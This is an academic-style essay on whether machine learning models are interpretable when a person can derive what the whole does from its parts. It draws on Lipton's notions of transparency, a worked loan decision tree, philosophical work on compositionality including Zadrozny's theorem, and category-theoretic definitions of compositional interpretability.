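# Human comprehensibility as a criterion for the interpretability of machine learning models

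## What it means to say a person can understand a model

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. A machine learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer has fitted to past examples, rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. Lenders use these models to score applicants, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a person will reoffend. An applicant, a judge or a regulator may reasonably want to know why a model produced a particular output.

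Researchers do not agree on what it means for a person to understand a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) found that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. One fairly natural answer is the composition criterion, which says that a model is interpretable to a person who can derive what the whole does from the meanings of its parts and the rules that combine them. This is close to how people ordinarily think of understanding a machine or a set of instructions. But it leaves much open, including how much time and memory the person may use.

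### Four kinds of model

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019) defines a version in which the output is positive if at least one rule applies and negative otherwise. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person can use each rule in a decision set independently of the others. In a rule list, by contrast, a rule is used only if no rule above it applies.

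A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, as a linear model does, and passes the result through a fixed, usually non-linear function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The network's inputs and final outputs usually mean something to people (a pixel's brightness, the label "cat"), but the numbers in between typically do not, as Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*.

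The field conventionally counts trees, rules and linear models as interpretable and neural networks as opaque. Tull and colleagues add that people accept a linear model as interpretable only when few of its weights are nonzero. Lipton's analysis helps explain this limit on size.

### Lipton's three notions of transparency

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives a person useful information about an output without necessarily revealing how the model produced it. He then distinguishes three notions of transparency.

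Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Lipton writes that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. The person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton also notes that "size" can mean the size of the model or the length of one calculation. The two can differ enormously. A full decision tree with 20 levels of questions contains 1,048,575 questions, but any one case passes through only 20 of them. A person could work through a case in minutes without seeing most of the tree.

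Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is a matter of judgement, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes, contrary to convention, that no type of model is interpretable just by being of that type. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron has eight weights, and a person with a calculator can work through it in a minute or two, while a linear model with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 multiplications. This comparison shows only that the small network is easier to simulate, and gives no reason to think that its weights mean anything.

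Lipton's second notion, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between an input and the outcome. Inputs do not meet this requirement if they have no names or if engineers have built them from complicated mixtures of other quantities. Lipton warns against accepting even the simple explanations without question. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. "Strength of association" is therefore an incomplete description of that weight, because its meaning depends on the other inputs, and a person who reads it alone may get the sign of the relationship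 wrong.

The third notion, algorithmic transparency, is about the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, though they generally could not prove this for modern deep networks when Lipton wrote. Such a proof is useful, but someone could know it and still have no idea what the trained model does with a particular applicant, so the composition criterion does not include algorithmic transparency.

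*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models commonly called interpretable, still sorts its candidates by all three of Lipton's notions, and it caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further than Lipton and nests the notions, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. Under that scheme, a small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent. The nesting fits trees with readable questions fairly well, but it is doubtful as a general claim about Lipton's notions, because a person can sometimes carry out every step of a model whose parts mean nothing to her.

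### How the composition criterion joins two of the notions

The composition criterion draws on both decomposability and simulatability. A person must understand what each part of the model means and be able to put those meanings together. A decision tree with a million plainly worded questions may meet the first requirement but have too many questions for anyone to meet the second.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) state a closely related idea in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They argue that an interpretation, which assigns human-understandable meanings to the parts of a model, should consist of "individually describable parts whose composition equals the whole". They treat decision trees and linear models as cases where the description can be complete, but argue that if someone divides a model up badly, even perfect descriptions of the parts will not together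 explain the whole.

The criterion requires a person to understand "what the whole does", which includes general facts such as which kinds of applicant can never get a loan. Simulatability, as Lipton describes it, does not require this, because a person who steps through a calculation learns the output for only one input. Running every possible input would reveal general facts, but Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, point out that the table of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, it would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. Deriving general facts from the model's parts avoids the need for this table.

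### A loan tree worked through

Consider a bank that decides on loans with a tree of three questions.

1. Is the applicant employed? If yes, approve. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the applicant have savings of at least 50,000? If no, refuse. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does the applicant own a home? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

The parts are the three questions and the two outcomes, "approve" and "refuse". An ordinary adult knows what each of them means. The combining rule is to start at question 1, follow the branch that matches each answer, and stop at the first outcome.

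Suppose an applicant has no job, has savings of 62,000 and rents a flat. The answer to question 1 is no, which leads to question 2. The answer to question 2 is yes, which leads to question 3. The answer to question 3 is no, so the outcome is "refuse". Following these three steps to the outcome is simulation in Lipton's sense.

A general statement takes a different kind of work. Two routes through the tree end in "approve". One is "employed". The other is "not employed, and savings of at least 50,000, and a homeowner". An applicant gets the loan if either route fits:

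employed, or (not employed and savings and homeowner).

The words "not employed" in the second route can be dropped, because anyone with savings and a home who does have a job gets the loan by the first route anyway. A shorter statement then covers every applicant: *the bank lends to people who have a job, and to people who have both savings and a home, and to nobody else.* Five of the eight possible combinations of answers lead to approval.

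The short statement also implies that savings and property make no difference for someone with a job. Nobody loses a loan by finding work, saving money or buying a house, since none of these ever counts against an applicant. The man with 62,000 and a rented flat would have got his loan if he had had a job or owned his home, but extra savings would not have helped him. Refused applicants want to know this sort of thing, and the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the wish to strengthen one's next application as a reason for demanding an explanation.

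Even here, the path through the tree is not quite the same as the reason for the decision. *No silver bullet*, a paper on whether people can explain the outputs of supposedly interpretable models by manual inspection, looks for the smallest set of an input's features that guarantees the output. The refused man's path contains three answers: no job, enough savings, no home. But "no job and no home" is enough for a refusal whatever his savings are, because without savings he would have been refused at question 2. A person who gives the whole path as the reason therefore includes his savings, which made no difference. To notice this, she has to compare branches, including parts of the tree that this applicant never reached.

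The same eight decisions can take other forms. A decision set expresses them in two rules: approve if employed; approve if savings and homeowner. A linear score gives two points for a job, one for savings and one for a home, and approves at two points or more. A single neuron that switches on when the score reaches two computes the same function, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* counts a network of one such neuron as simulatable. The decision set gives the general statement almost word for word. A reader has to work that statement out from the score, though the weights also have a readable meaning (a job is worth as much as savings and a home together). So how easily a person can understand a model depends partly on the form in which it is presented, even when the function is the same.

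### The same tree without the meanings

Now suppose the bank replaces the questions in the tree with "Is A true?", "Is B true?" and "Is C true?", and the outcomes with "1" and "0", then hands the tree to a clerk. Each application arrives as a card with three ticks or crosses. The clerk can process every card without error. The tree is the same size and each case takes the same number of steps, so the tree is exactly as simulatable as before. If she is good at logic, she can even derive a general formula, "A, or both B and C".

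A person may be able to run a loan-approval tree by hand without knowing what its parts mean. She cannot say who gets a loan, judge whether the rule is prudent, cruel or illegal, or advise a refused applicant. The nested scheme leaves out this case. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example in which the meaning is added. They start with a table whose columns have no names, then label the inputs "one" and "red" and the output "even". With these labels, a person can describe an object in her own terms, work out for herself whether the number is even, and compare her answer with the table's.

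The labels also have to be right. If somebody swapped the wording of questions 1 and 3, the clerk would make no mistake in her reasoning but would falsely conclude that the bank lends to every homeowner, and to other people only if they have savings and a job. Gauderis and colleagues formally require the labels on a model's components to agree with what those components compute.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) leaves meaning out of its definition of interpretability, which is a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, independently of any knowledge of the subject. On this view, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether its constant has the true value or the value 1. The lettered loan tree would presumably be as interpretable as the original, or nearly so. The dispute is partly about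 words, since the paper treats a model's scientific content separately, as "explainability". It also accepts that giving meanings to components helps people approximate what a model does. But the applicant, the regulator and the bank's directors are asking about people and money, and a definition that the lettered tree can satisfy does not capture what they want.

### Two readings of the criterion

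"Can derive" in the composition criterion has two readings. The in-principle reading sets no limit on the person's time, memory or tools. The in-practice reading applies to a real person, who has limited time and limited working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information while they think. The three-question tree passes on both readings. The tree with a million plainly worded questions passes in principle but almost certainly fails in practice.

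The in-principle reading is permissive, perhaps too much so. With unlimited time, a person could step through any finite model on every input, so requiring simulation excludes nothing, and a model can fail only if its parts lack meaning. Barbiero and colleagues accept something like this, writing that any function is interpretable in principle, though not every user will find it easy to understand. A neural network is then a borderline case, because each of its weights has meaning only in a thin, arithmetical sense ("multiply by 0.37"), and whether the network passes depends on whether that counts. Gauderis and colleagues think that complete knowledge of such low-level components leaves a network's behaviour opaque.

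On the in-practice reading, whether a model is interpretable depends on the person and the situation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* requires that a human be able to understand every part of a decomposable model without additional tools, and it accepts that a linear model that is clear to a statistician may need charts for a lay audience. It matters whether pencil and paper count as tools, because a person who uses them has much less to remember.

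Different evidence bears on the in-principle and in-practice readings. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains a parallel choice in philosophy of language, between a claim about what determines a sentence's meaning and a claim about how speakers work it out. Arguments and proofs can support the in-principle reading by showing that the meanings of the parts determine what the whole does. Experiments on people can hardly refute it, since anyone who failed might have succeeded with more time and paper. For the in-practice reading, such experiments are the main evidence, along with what psychologists know about memory. Researchers can enlarge a model while keeping its questions familiar, and see whether accuracy falls and whether extra time or written notes restore it. They can also keep the size fixed and replace real words with letters. In that second design,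 participants would have to answer questions about applicants in general, not just give outputs, because the clerk with the lettered cards gets every output right.

Attempts to explain neural networks provide a different kind of evidence, about whether the networks contain meaningful parts. None of this evidence can settle which reading of "interpretable" is right, because that depends on why someone needs to understand the model. An auditor with a month and a computer can work with a much larger decision tree than a loan officer with the applicant sitting across the desk.

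## What theories of meaning say about understanding a whole from its parts

The composition criterion concerns whether a person can understand a model from its parts, and philosophers and linguists have long asked the same question about sentences. A person who knows the words and grammar of English can usually understand an English sentence she has never seen. The usual explanation is that English is compositional, which means that the meanings of the parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Many writers call this Frege's principle, after the German logician Gottlob Frege, but Russin and colleagues point out that Frege never explicitly formulated it. His former student Rudolf Carnap did, and named it after him. Richard Montague, another logician, gave it a mathematical form in 1970.

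### The principle as an equation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains Montague's version with the sentence "Caesar conquered Gaul". For a rule of grammar that joins two expressions, the requirement is

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

Here a is "Caesar" and b is "conquered Gaul". F is the rule that puts a noun phrase in front of a verb phrase, so F(a, b) is the sentence "Caesar conquered Gaul". The function m maps each expression to its meaning. On a simple account, m(a) is the man Caesar and m(b) is the set of people who conquered Gaul. G is the rule for meanings that corresponds to F. It gives "true" if the man belongs to the set and "false" if he does not. The same G has to work for every sentence that F builds, so it gives "false" for "Cicero conquered Gaul". Mathematicians call m a homomorphism when every rule F has a matching G.

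The loan tree fits this pattern. Let the meaning of a question be the set of applicants who answer yes to it, and the meaning of a tree be the set of applicants it approves. When a question sits on top of two smaller trees, G combines the applicants who answer yes and are approved by the "yes" tree with those who answer no and are approved by the "no" tree. The bottom question approves homeowners. With the savings question above it, the tree approves homeowners with enough savings. With the employment question on top, it approves everyone with a job, plus homeowners without a job who have enough savings. A person can reach this general statement about the bank's lending in this way without running any applicants through the tree.

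Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, derives a test from the equation. Since G receives only meanings, replacing a part with another that has the same meaning cannot change the meaning of the whole. Anyone who claims that a language is not compositional therefore has to find two expressions with the same meaning for which this replacement does change the meaning of the whole.

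If the meaning of a sentence is just "true" or "false", it is easy to find two sentences that have the same meaning but can't be swapped within a larger sentence without changing its meaning. "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero" are both true, but only the second stays true with "necessarily" in front of it. Carnap solved this by using a richer kind of meaning, which records whether the sentence is true in each possible situation. The two sentences then differ in meaning, so they are no longer a counterexample to compositionality. Whether a language is compositional thus depends on what one counts as a meaning, and theorists have a good deal of freedom in choosing.

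### Productivity and systematicity

The most common argument for compositionality starts from productivity, the ability to understand new sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sentence about a book thief who takes short books first because they are easier to hide in a large coat. Almost nobody has seen that sentence before, but English speakers understand it at once, whereas someone has to explain a new word such as "lugubrious" to them. According to the argument, knowing the words and the rules of grammar is enough to understand the sentence. It would be hard to see why this was enough if anything else affected the meaning.

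The argument from systematicity, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made prominent in 1988, is based on people's ability to recombine the parts of sentences they understand. People who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake", for example, can generally understand "the dog is awake". But the pattern doesn't always hold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch", and it is not obvious what that phrase would mean.

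Both arguments infer compositionality as the best explanation of what people can do, so they weaken if there are other good explanations. In chess notation, for example, "Nb5" means that a knight moves to the square b5, but the symbols do not give the square it came from. A reader who has followed the game from the start can work that out, even in a game she has never seen before, because she also uses the starting position and the order of play. Her understanding is productive although the notation, on the natural account of what its symbols mean, is not compositional. Similarly, someone who correctly predicts a bank's decisions may be drawing on what she knows about banks.

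A speaker might also have memorised the meanings of whole sentences. Russin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Gareth Evans's toy language, which has ten names and ten predicates, giving 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another knows 100 separate sentence meanings. The two would behave identically on those 100 sentences. Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker then understands the other nine sentences that contain it. Only the first speaker should be able to do this. This also seems to be the right kind of test of whether a person understands a model, because someone who has seen enough of a small model's decisions could just remember them.

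### Idioms and context

Nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket" that to "kick the bucket" is to die. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimates that English has about 25,000 idioms. A defender of compositionality can treat each idiom as one long word, but needs a reason other than wanting to save the principle. Treating idioms this way is also awkward when their wording can vary. Nefdt and Potts (2024) observe in *Compositionality* that people who "pull strings" can also "pull legal strings", where "legal" contributes its ordinary meaning. Productivity doesn't rule out such exceptions, because it requires only that people understand most new phrases from their parts.

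Context is a more general difficulty, because the same words with the same grammar can seem true on one occasion and false on another. The philosopher Charles Travis imagined a brown Japanese maple leaf that someone has painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration, and false if she is identifying the species. One reply is that the sentence is true both times, though misleading the second time. Another is that the meaning of "green" changes with the occasion. This preserves the principle of compositionality, but a person would then need to know how the meaning of "green" varies, as well as what it usually is.

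Models have parts of both sorts. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk resembles Travis's "green" because its sign can depend on which other inputs are in the model. The model is still compositional in the formal sense, since the arithmetic is the same whatever else it contains. But a person who sums up the weight in a few words may apply that summary to another model where it is wrong. A rule with hand-written exceptions is more like a language with idioms. A person can memorize a few exceptions and derive everything else, so it would be too strict to call such a model uninterpretable because of them, though this is less clear when there are 25,000.

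### Artificial languages

Experiments with invented languages give more direct evidence that compositional structure helps people. In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn* (2024), Galke, Ram and Raviv describe a large preregistered study in which adults learned languages with different amounts of structure, and then repeat the procedure with neural networks. The ten languages had emerged among groups of people communicating in an earlier experiment. Their labels described four unfamiliar shapes moving across a screen in various directions. The labels for one shape moving in two directions might be "kuim" and "goom" in an unstructured language, but "fest-ii" and "fest-ui" in a highly structured one, where the first part stays the same.

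The researchers scored each language by how closely differences between labels tracked differences between scenes. People learned the more structured languages faster and better. They also labelled new scenes more systematically and agreed with one another more often on those labels. For one new scene, most learners of a fairly structured language produced "muif-i", recombining two pieces they already knew. Participants misremembered about a third of the labels they had studied, but their errors were closer to the correct labels in the more structured languages.

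This is decent evidence that people use compositional structure when it is available, including for cases they have not seen. It bears on the composition criterion only indirectly, because the criterion is about someone who already knows what the parts mean and has to combine many of them. Here the labels combined only two features, and participants had to discover the parts themselves. Galke and colleagues found the same advantage in a language model (GPT-3.5) and in small networks trained from scratch. They suggest that networks may benefit because the parts of a structured language recur in many labels, which gives the networks more practice with each part. Such repetition may also explain some of the advantage in people.

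### Zadrozny's theorem

So far the question has been whether people rely on compositionality. But it is also possible to doubt whether the principle excludes anything. In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings at all can be recast as a compositional one. Take any collection of expressions built by joining smaller ones, and any function m that gives each expression a meaning. Then there is a new function μ such that, for all expressions s and t,

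μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The dot joins two expressions. Each new meaning μ(s) is itself a function, which works like a two-column table. The first equation requires that looking up the new meaning of t in the table for s gives the new meaning of the joined expression, so μ is compositional. The second equation requires that looking up s in its own table gives the old meaning of s, so every old meaning can be recovered from the new one.

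Zadrozny illustrates this with "high wall" and "high seas". The second is an idiom for the open sea. The new meaning of "high" is a table with three rows:

| Look up | Result |
|---|---|
| the word "high" | the old meaning of "high" |
| the new meaning of "wall" | the new meaning of "high wall" |
| the new meaning of "seas" | the new meaning of "high seas" |

The new meaning of "high seas" is a table that leads to "open sea". The idiom's meaning now follows from the meanings of its two words, as the principle requires, but only because someone has written it into the meaning of "high". If the language gains the word "building", the table needs another row. Nobody could learn this meaning of "high" before using it to work out what "high seas" means, because learning it requires knowing what "high seas" means. Zadrozny remarks that the same trick works with letters as the meaningful parts.

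Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition is "formally vacuous", and proposed that the combining function should also be "systematic", meaning that it belongs to some restricted class such as the polynomials. For example, if the numeral 307 is split into "30" and "7", its value is 10 × 30 + 7, and the same polynomial works for every numeral. If the first digit is split off instead, the pieces are "3" and "07", and he proved that no polynomial in the values of the two pieces gives the right answer for every numeral. In fact, no function of those values can, because "7" and "07" both have the value 7, but putting a 3 in front gives 37 in one case and 307 in the other. By Westerståhl's test, the values are therefore not compositional under this way of splitting numerals.

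An easy repair is to define a numeral's meaning as its value together with its number of digits. Putting the digit d in front of a numeral with value v and k digits then gives a numeral with value d × 10ᵏ + v and k + 1 digits. Like Zadrozny's tables, this repair changes the meanings to make the principle hold, but a child could learn the new meanings from a few examples and apply them to numerals she has never seen. So the objection to the tables cannot be merely that they change the meanings.

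### Replies to the theorem

Westerståhl thinks that the theorem has no interesting consequences. He gets the same result without any real mathematics by letting the new meaning of each expression be a pair, the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so there are no synonyms from which to build a counterexample. He argues that Zadrozny's tables likewise give different meanings to former synonyms, without any reason to think that the meanings really differ. Lappin and Zadrozny (2000), in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, dispute this criticism and defend a version of the encoding that preserves synonymy. They add that a theory of meaning can be systematic without being compositional. Even if they are right about synonyms, that does not make a table of answers any easier to learn.

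Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier gave a different reply in 1998. As Nefdt and Potts summarise it, being able to give a compositional treatment does not mean that one should. A linguist who says that "pull strings" is not compositional is making a claim about how the idiom works, and a rival description that treats it as compositional need not refute that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Josh Dever for the more general point that compositionality constrains a theory only together with assumptions about grammar, what the words mean and what the wholes mean.

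These replies are compatible with the theorem, and I do not think Zadrozny would reject most of them, since he too wanted further constraints.

In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, he later suggested reserving the word "compositional" for the simplest assignment of meanings that obeys the principle. He measures simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given code. By this measure, the rule for numerals would be simpler than a long table of special cases.

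### What follows for models

The weakness that Zadrozny exposed also applies to models. In the talk *No One Metric is Enough!*, Pavlick (2022) points out that neural networks meet the weak definition of compositionality "by construction". Each layer's numbers are a fixed function of the numbers in the layer before. If having parts and rules for combining them made a model interpretable, every neural network and every computer program would be interpretable.

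Assigning meanings to a model's parts does not ensure that a person can understand the whole from them if the meanings can be anything. For example, an interpretation of a loan model with 20 yes/no inputs could define "employed" as the complete list of the model's decisions for employed applicants, which has 2¹⁹ (524,288) lines. Every decision about an employed applicant follows from this definition, but a person who has learned the list has memorised half of the model's behaviour without deriving any of it.

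The composition criterion therefore needs the meanings of the parts to be fixed independently of what the whole does. It is reasonable to require that a person can learn what a part means from some cases, and that this meaning then holds in cases she has not seen. She need not learn each part in isolation. Frege held that words have meaning only within a sentence, and a child might well learn "four" from sentences like "Jupiter has four moons". "Owns a home" easily meets the requirement, since we can use a land registry to find out who owns a home without looking at any loan decisions.

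The person must also be able to understand the meaning, which a short description does not guarantee. For example, "multiply by 0.37" is short, but an applicant learns nothing from it.

### Whether understanding the parts is already understanding the whole

The philosopher Paul Horwich thinks there is much less to explain here than most people suppose. In *A fresh look at compositionality*, he argues that for "Mars rotates" to mean what it does is simply for it to result from applying a word that means ROTATES to a word that means MARS. He had already concluded in *The Composition of Meanings* (1997) that compositionality does not constrain how words get their meanings. He also wrote that, idioms aside, understanding one of one's own complex expressions is "nothing over and above understanding its parts and knowing how they are combined".

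If the same were true of models, anyone who understood each question in a million-question tree and knew how the questions were arranged would understand the tree without having to derive anything further.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, reply that this confuses two senses of "understand". In one sense, a person understands an expression if she has all the information that determines its meaning. In the other, she has grasped the meaning at a particular moment. In their first example, a reader is given the full vocabulary and grammar of "Dogs dogs dogs dog dog dogs", in which "dog" is both a noun and a verb, and can still fail to understand the sentence. In their second, someone knows that she started with three dollars in her bank account, deposited two and withdrew one. She has all the information that determines her balance, but she still has to calculate it.

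Horwich answers that knowledge of meaning is implicit, so people can understand a sentence without making an inference. He adds that if understanding a sentence required an inference in some inner language, understanding that language would require another inference, and so on without end. Fodor and Lepore see no reason why implicit beliefs can't come from inference. They also deny the regress, because a person can think in the inner language without having to translate it.

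Horwich may be right about short sentences, which people seem to understand without effort, but the bank account is the better comparison for models. A person can know the loan tree's three questions and their order without having noticed that savings make no difference to an applicant with a job. Horwich's own view of meaning supports this comparison. He takes the meaning of a whole to be its construction, but the composition criterion is about what the whole does, and a person can know how something is built without knowing how it behaves. Fodor and Lepore's two senses of understanding also correspond fairly well to the two readings of the criterion. The in-principle reading requires only that a person have all the relevant information, while the in-practice reading also requires the person to work out the answer.

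### How much work it takes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Pagin, Stephen Schiffer and Dever in connection with the objection that productivity, the ability to understand new sentences, requires only that speakers can compute the meanings of those sentences, perhaps using the words themselves as well as their meanings. This weakens the argument for compositionality. Neither side of the dispute measures how much computation is needed. The amount matters because a meaning can be computable and still take far too long to compute, and compositional structure can reduce the computation required.

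It does so because G receives only the meanings of the immediate parts. Nefdt and Potts give the example of "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten". If these two sentences have the same meaning, no later rule that works on that meaning can depend on which noun was the subject. This lets a person forget how a part was built once she knows its meaning. For example, once she has worked out that the lower two questions of the loan tree approve homeowners with savings, she can replace them with that phrase and stop thinking about the branches.

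Working upwards takes one step per question, so a tree of a million questions would take under twelve days at one step a second without a break. But each step is easy only if the intermediate results stay short, like "homeowners with savings". In a large, irregular tree, the description of who gets approved by a branch may be nearly as long as the branch itself, which leaves the reader with almost as much to remember. With Zadrozny's tables, each combination takes a single look-up, but somebody has to store the tables.

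### What conceptual argument can settle

Argument alone can settle some claims about interpretability. The theorem shows that parts and combining rules are not sufficient. Westerståhl's test can also show that a particular interpretation is incomplete. If two components of a model have the same label, but replacing one with the other changes what the model does, the label leaves something out.

It is much harder to show by argument that composition is *necessary* for understanding. The chess player follows games from a notation whose symbols do not fully determine the moves, and large language models handle new sentences in ways researchers are still investigating. Nefdt and Potts report signs that these models develop partly compositional analyses on their own, which would make them a weaker counterexample than they first seem.

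Argument also cannot show what people actually do. Nefdt and Potts distinguish a structure that someone could in principle analyse compositionally from a process in which people actually combine the meanings of the parts. English speakers could work out "better late than never" from its words, but they may just remember it. A proof about a decision tree concerns the structure, while whether a loan officer derives the bank's policy from the tree is a question about the process. Correct answers to familiar cases would not settle that question, because the officer could have memorised them, as a speaker could memorise the sentences of Evans's toy language. A researcher could instead add a question to the tree, explain what it means, and ask the officer who gets a loan now.

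## Mathematical definitions of a model that can be understood from its parts

The composition criterion is informal as stated. A mathematical version would let researchers check a model against it, or program a computer to search for models that meet it. Tull et al. and Gauderis et al. have each proposed one using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they fit together. Both groups distinguish between how a model's parts are connected, what the parts compute, and what they mean to a person.

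### Boxes and wires

Tull and colleagues start with a diagram in which each wire stands for a variable and each box for a process that turns its input wires into its output wires. One of their examples predicts how slippery the floor will be outside a house. A "season" wire feeds two boxes, one for whether the sprinkler is on and one for rainfall. Their outputs feed a third box, for how wet the ground is, and a fourth box turns wetness into slipperiness. At this stage the diagram is only syntax, meaning that it records how the boxes are connected but not what each box computes.

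The next step is to assign each wire a set of possible values and each box a function. The season wire has four values, the sprinkler wire has 0 and 1, and the other wires carry real numbers. Suppose that in summer the sprinkler box returns 1 and the rainfall box returns 20. The third box might add 30 to the rainfall value if the sprinkler is on, giving 50, and the fourth might divide that by 100, giving 0.5.

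This assignment has to preserve the structure of the diagram. If imp(f) is the function that implements box f, then

imp(f followed by g) = imp(f) followed by imp(g).

This is Montague's equation with "connect two boxes" in place of a rule of grammar. Category theorists call such a map a functor. Specifying the function for each box also specifies the function for every diagram built from those boxes. Pavlick pointed out that neural networks meet this condition too, so it is not enough to make a model understandable from its parts.

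The last step is an interpretation, which assigns human terms to the parts. An *abstract* interpretation gives wires and boxes names, such as "sprinkler". A *concrete* interpretation also gives meanings to particular values, such as 0 for "off" and 1 for "on". A value's meaning depends on its wire, so 0.5 might be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. A wire counts as concretely interpreted only if all its values have meanings. Strictly, the slipperiness wire does not count, because only its values from 0 to 1 stand for degrees of slipperiness.

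An interpretation is complete if every wire and box has a human term, and partial if some do not. Tull and colleagues call a model with a complete interpretation "compositionally interpretable". They leave it to the researcher or user to decide which terms are "human-friendly".

### A decision tree and a transformer

In their diagram for a decision tree, each question is a box with one wire in and two wires out, for "yes" and "no". Each wire carries the applicant's details and a true/false signal. A question box that receives "true" sends "true" along the wire that matches the answer and "false" along the other, while one that receives "false" sends "false" along both. Each outcome box returns its value if it receives "true" and 0 otherwise, and a final box adds the results.

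In the three-question loan tree, approval is 1 and refusal is −1. For the unemployed man with savings of 62,000 and a rented flat, the "true" signal passes along the "no", "yes" and "no" wires to a refusal box, which returns −1. Every other outcome box returns 0, so the sum is −1. The interpretation is complete and concrete because all the wires, values and boxes have plain meanings.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, also has an exact diagram. The first box turns each word into a list of numbers, and another adds information about the word's position. Components called attention heads then combine information from different words. Each head computes three more lists for every word, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the queries with the keys and uses the results as weights for adding up the values. As in other neural networks, neither these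 lists nor the boxes that produce them have a meaning by default, so the interpretation is only partial.

Researchers may find meanings for some of these parts afterwards, and Tull and colleagues mention work suggesting that certain heads detect grammatical features. They doubt that this will extend to whole networks. There is no particular reason to expect a network to use human concepts, and some training methods favour spreading information over many neurons.

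A complete interpretation lets a person derive general facts from the diagram. For example, no path leads from the sprinkler to the rainfall, so turning the sprinkler off cannot change the model's rainfall figure. A person can also replace the sprinkler box with one that always returns "off" to see what the model predicts for a house whose sprinkler is broken. These conclusions apply to the real house only if the connections in the model match the real causes. In a typical neural network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so a person can rarely draw conclusions from missing paths.

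### Whether a huge model is as interpretable as a small one

Tull and colleagues reject the usual limit on size. They think a "huge" rule-based model is as interpretable as a small one if every variable and process in it has a concrete meaning. At worst, a person would need a software tool to trace its decisions. They treat size as a question of simplicity, separate from interpretability.

This follows from their definition, which applies to each part separately and does not limit the number of parts. A tool would give the person what she lacks for tracing a single decision. It could also answer many general questions about a very large tree. For instance, it would check each branch that ends in approval to find out whether anyone without a job can get a loan.

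A large decision set is harder to analyze. Suppose a bank has several thousand rules, each approving applicants who meet three plainly worded yes/no conditions, and a regulator asks whether the bank ever refuses anybody. This question is a form of the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Software can solve many large examples but may take too long on others, even when every rule is readable. With five rules, a person could probably find the answer on paper.

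So the claim is right about tracing decisions. It is also right if it means "in principle", since checking every possible applicant would eventually answer the regulator's question. But it is wrong if it means "in practice", because a model can be too large for even a person with good software to derive what the whole model does.

The definition also allows diagrams that are too coarse. Tull and colleagues let the researcher choose the level of detail, from single neurons up to one box for an entire model. Someone could draw a neural network that assesses loan applications as a single box, label its inputs and outputs, and label the box "decides on loans". Every wire, value and box would then have a human term, so the interpretation would be complete and concrete, but nobody would have learned how the network decides. Tull and colleagues plainly do not intend this. They emphasise the benefits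 of "rich" structure with many parts that people can recombine, but their definition of a complete interpretation does not require such structure.

### Making labels agree with behaviour

Gauderis and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, take over these diagrams and add further conditions. They consider two ways to label a part. The first goes by its place in the diagram, as when the bank's plan of the loan tree labels the top box "Is the applicant employed?". The second goes by behaviour, as when an investigator ignores the plan, tries the box on many applicants, and names what it does. The two have to agree for every box f:

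label from structure(f) = label from behaviour(imp(f)).

If someone has swapped the wording of questions 1 and 3, the investigator finds "homeowner" where the plan lists "employed", and the condition fails. Gauderis and colleagues argue that each kind of label is inadequate alone, because labels based only on structure may not match what the parts do, and labels based only on behaviour describe what a model does without describing how.

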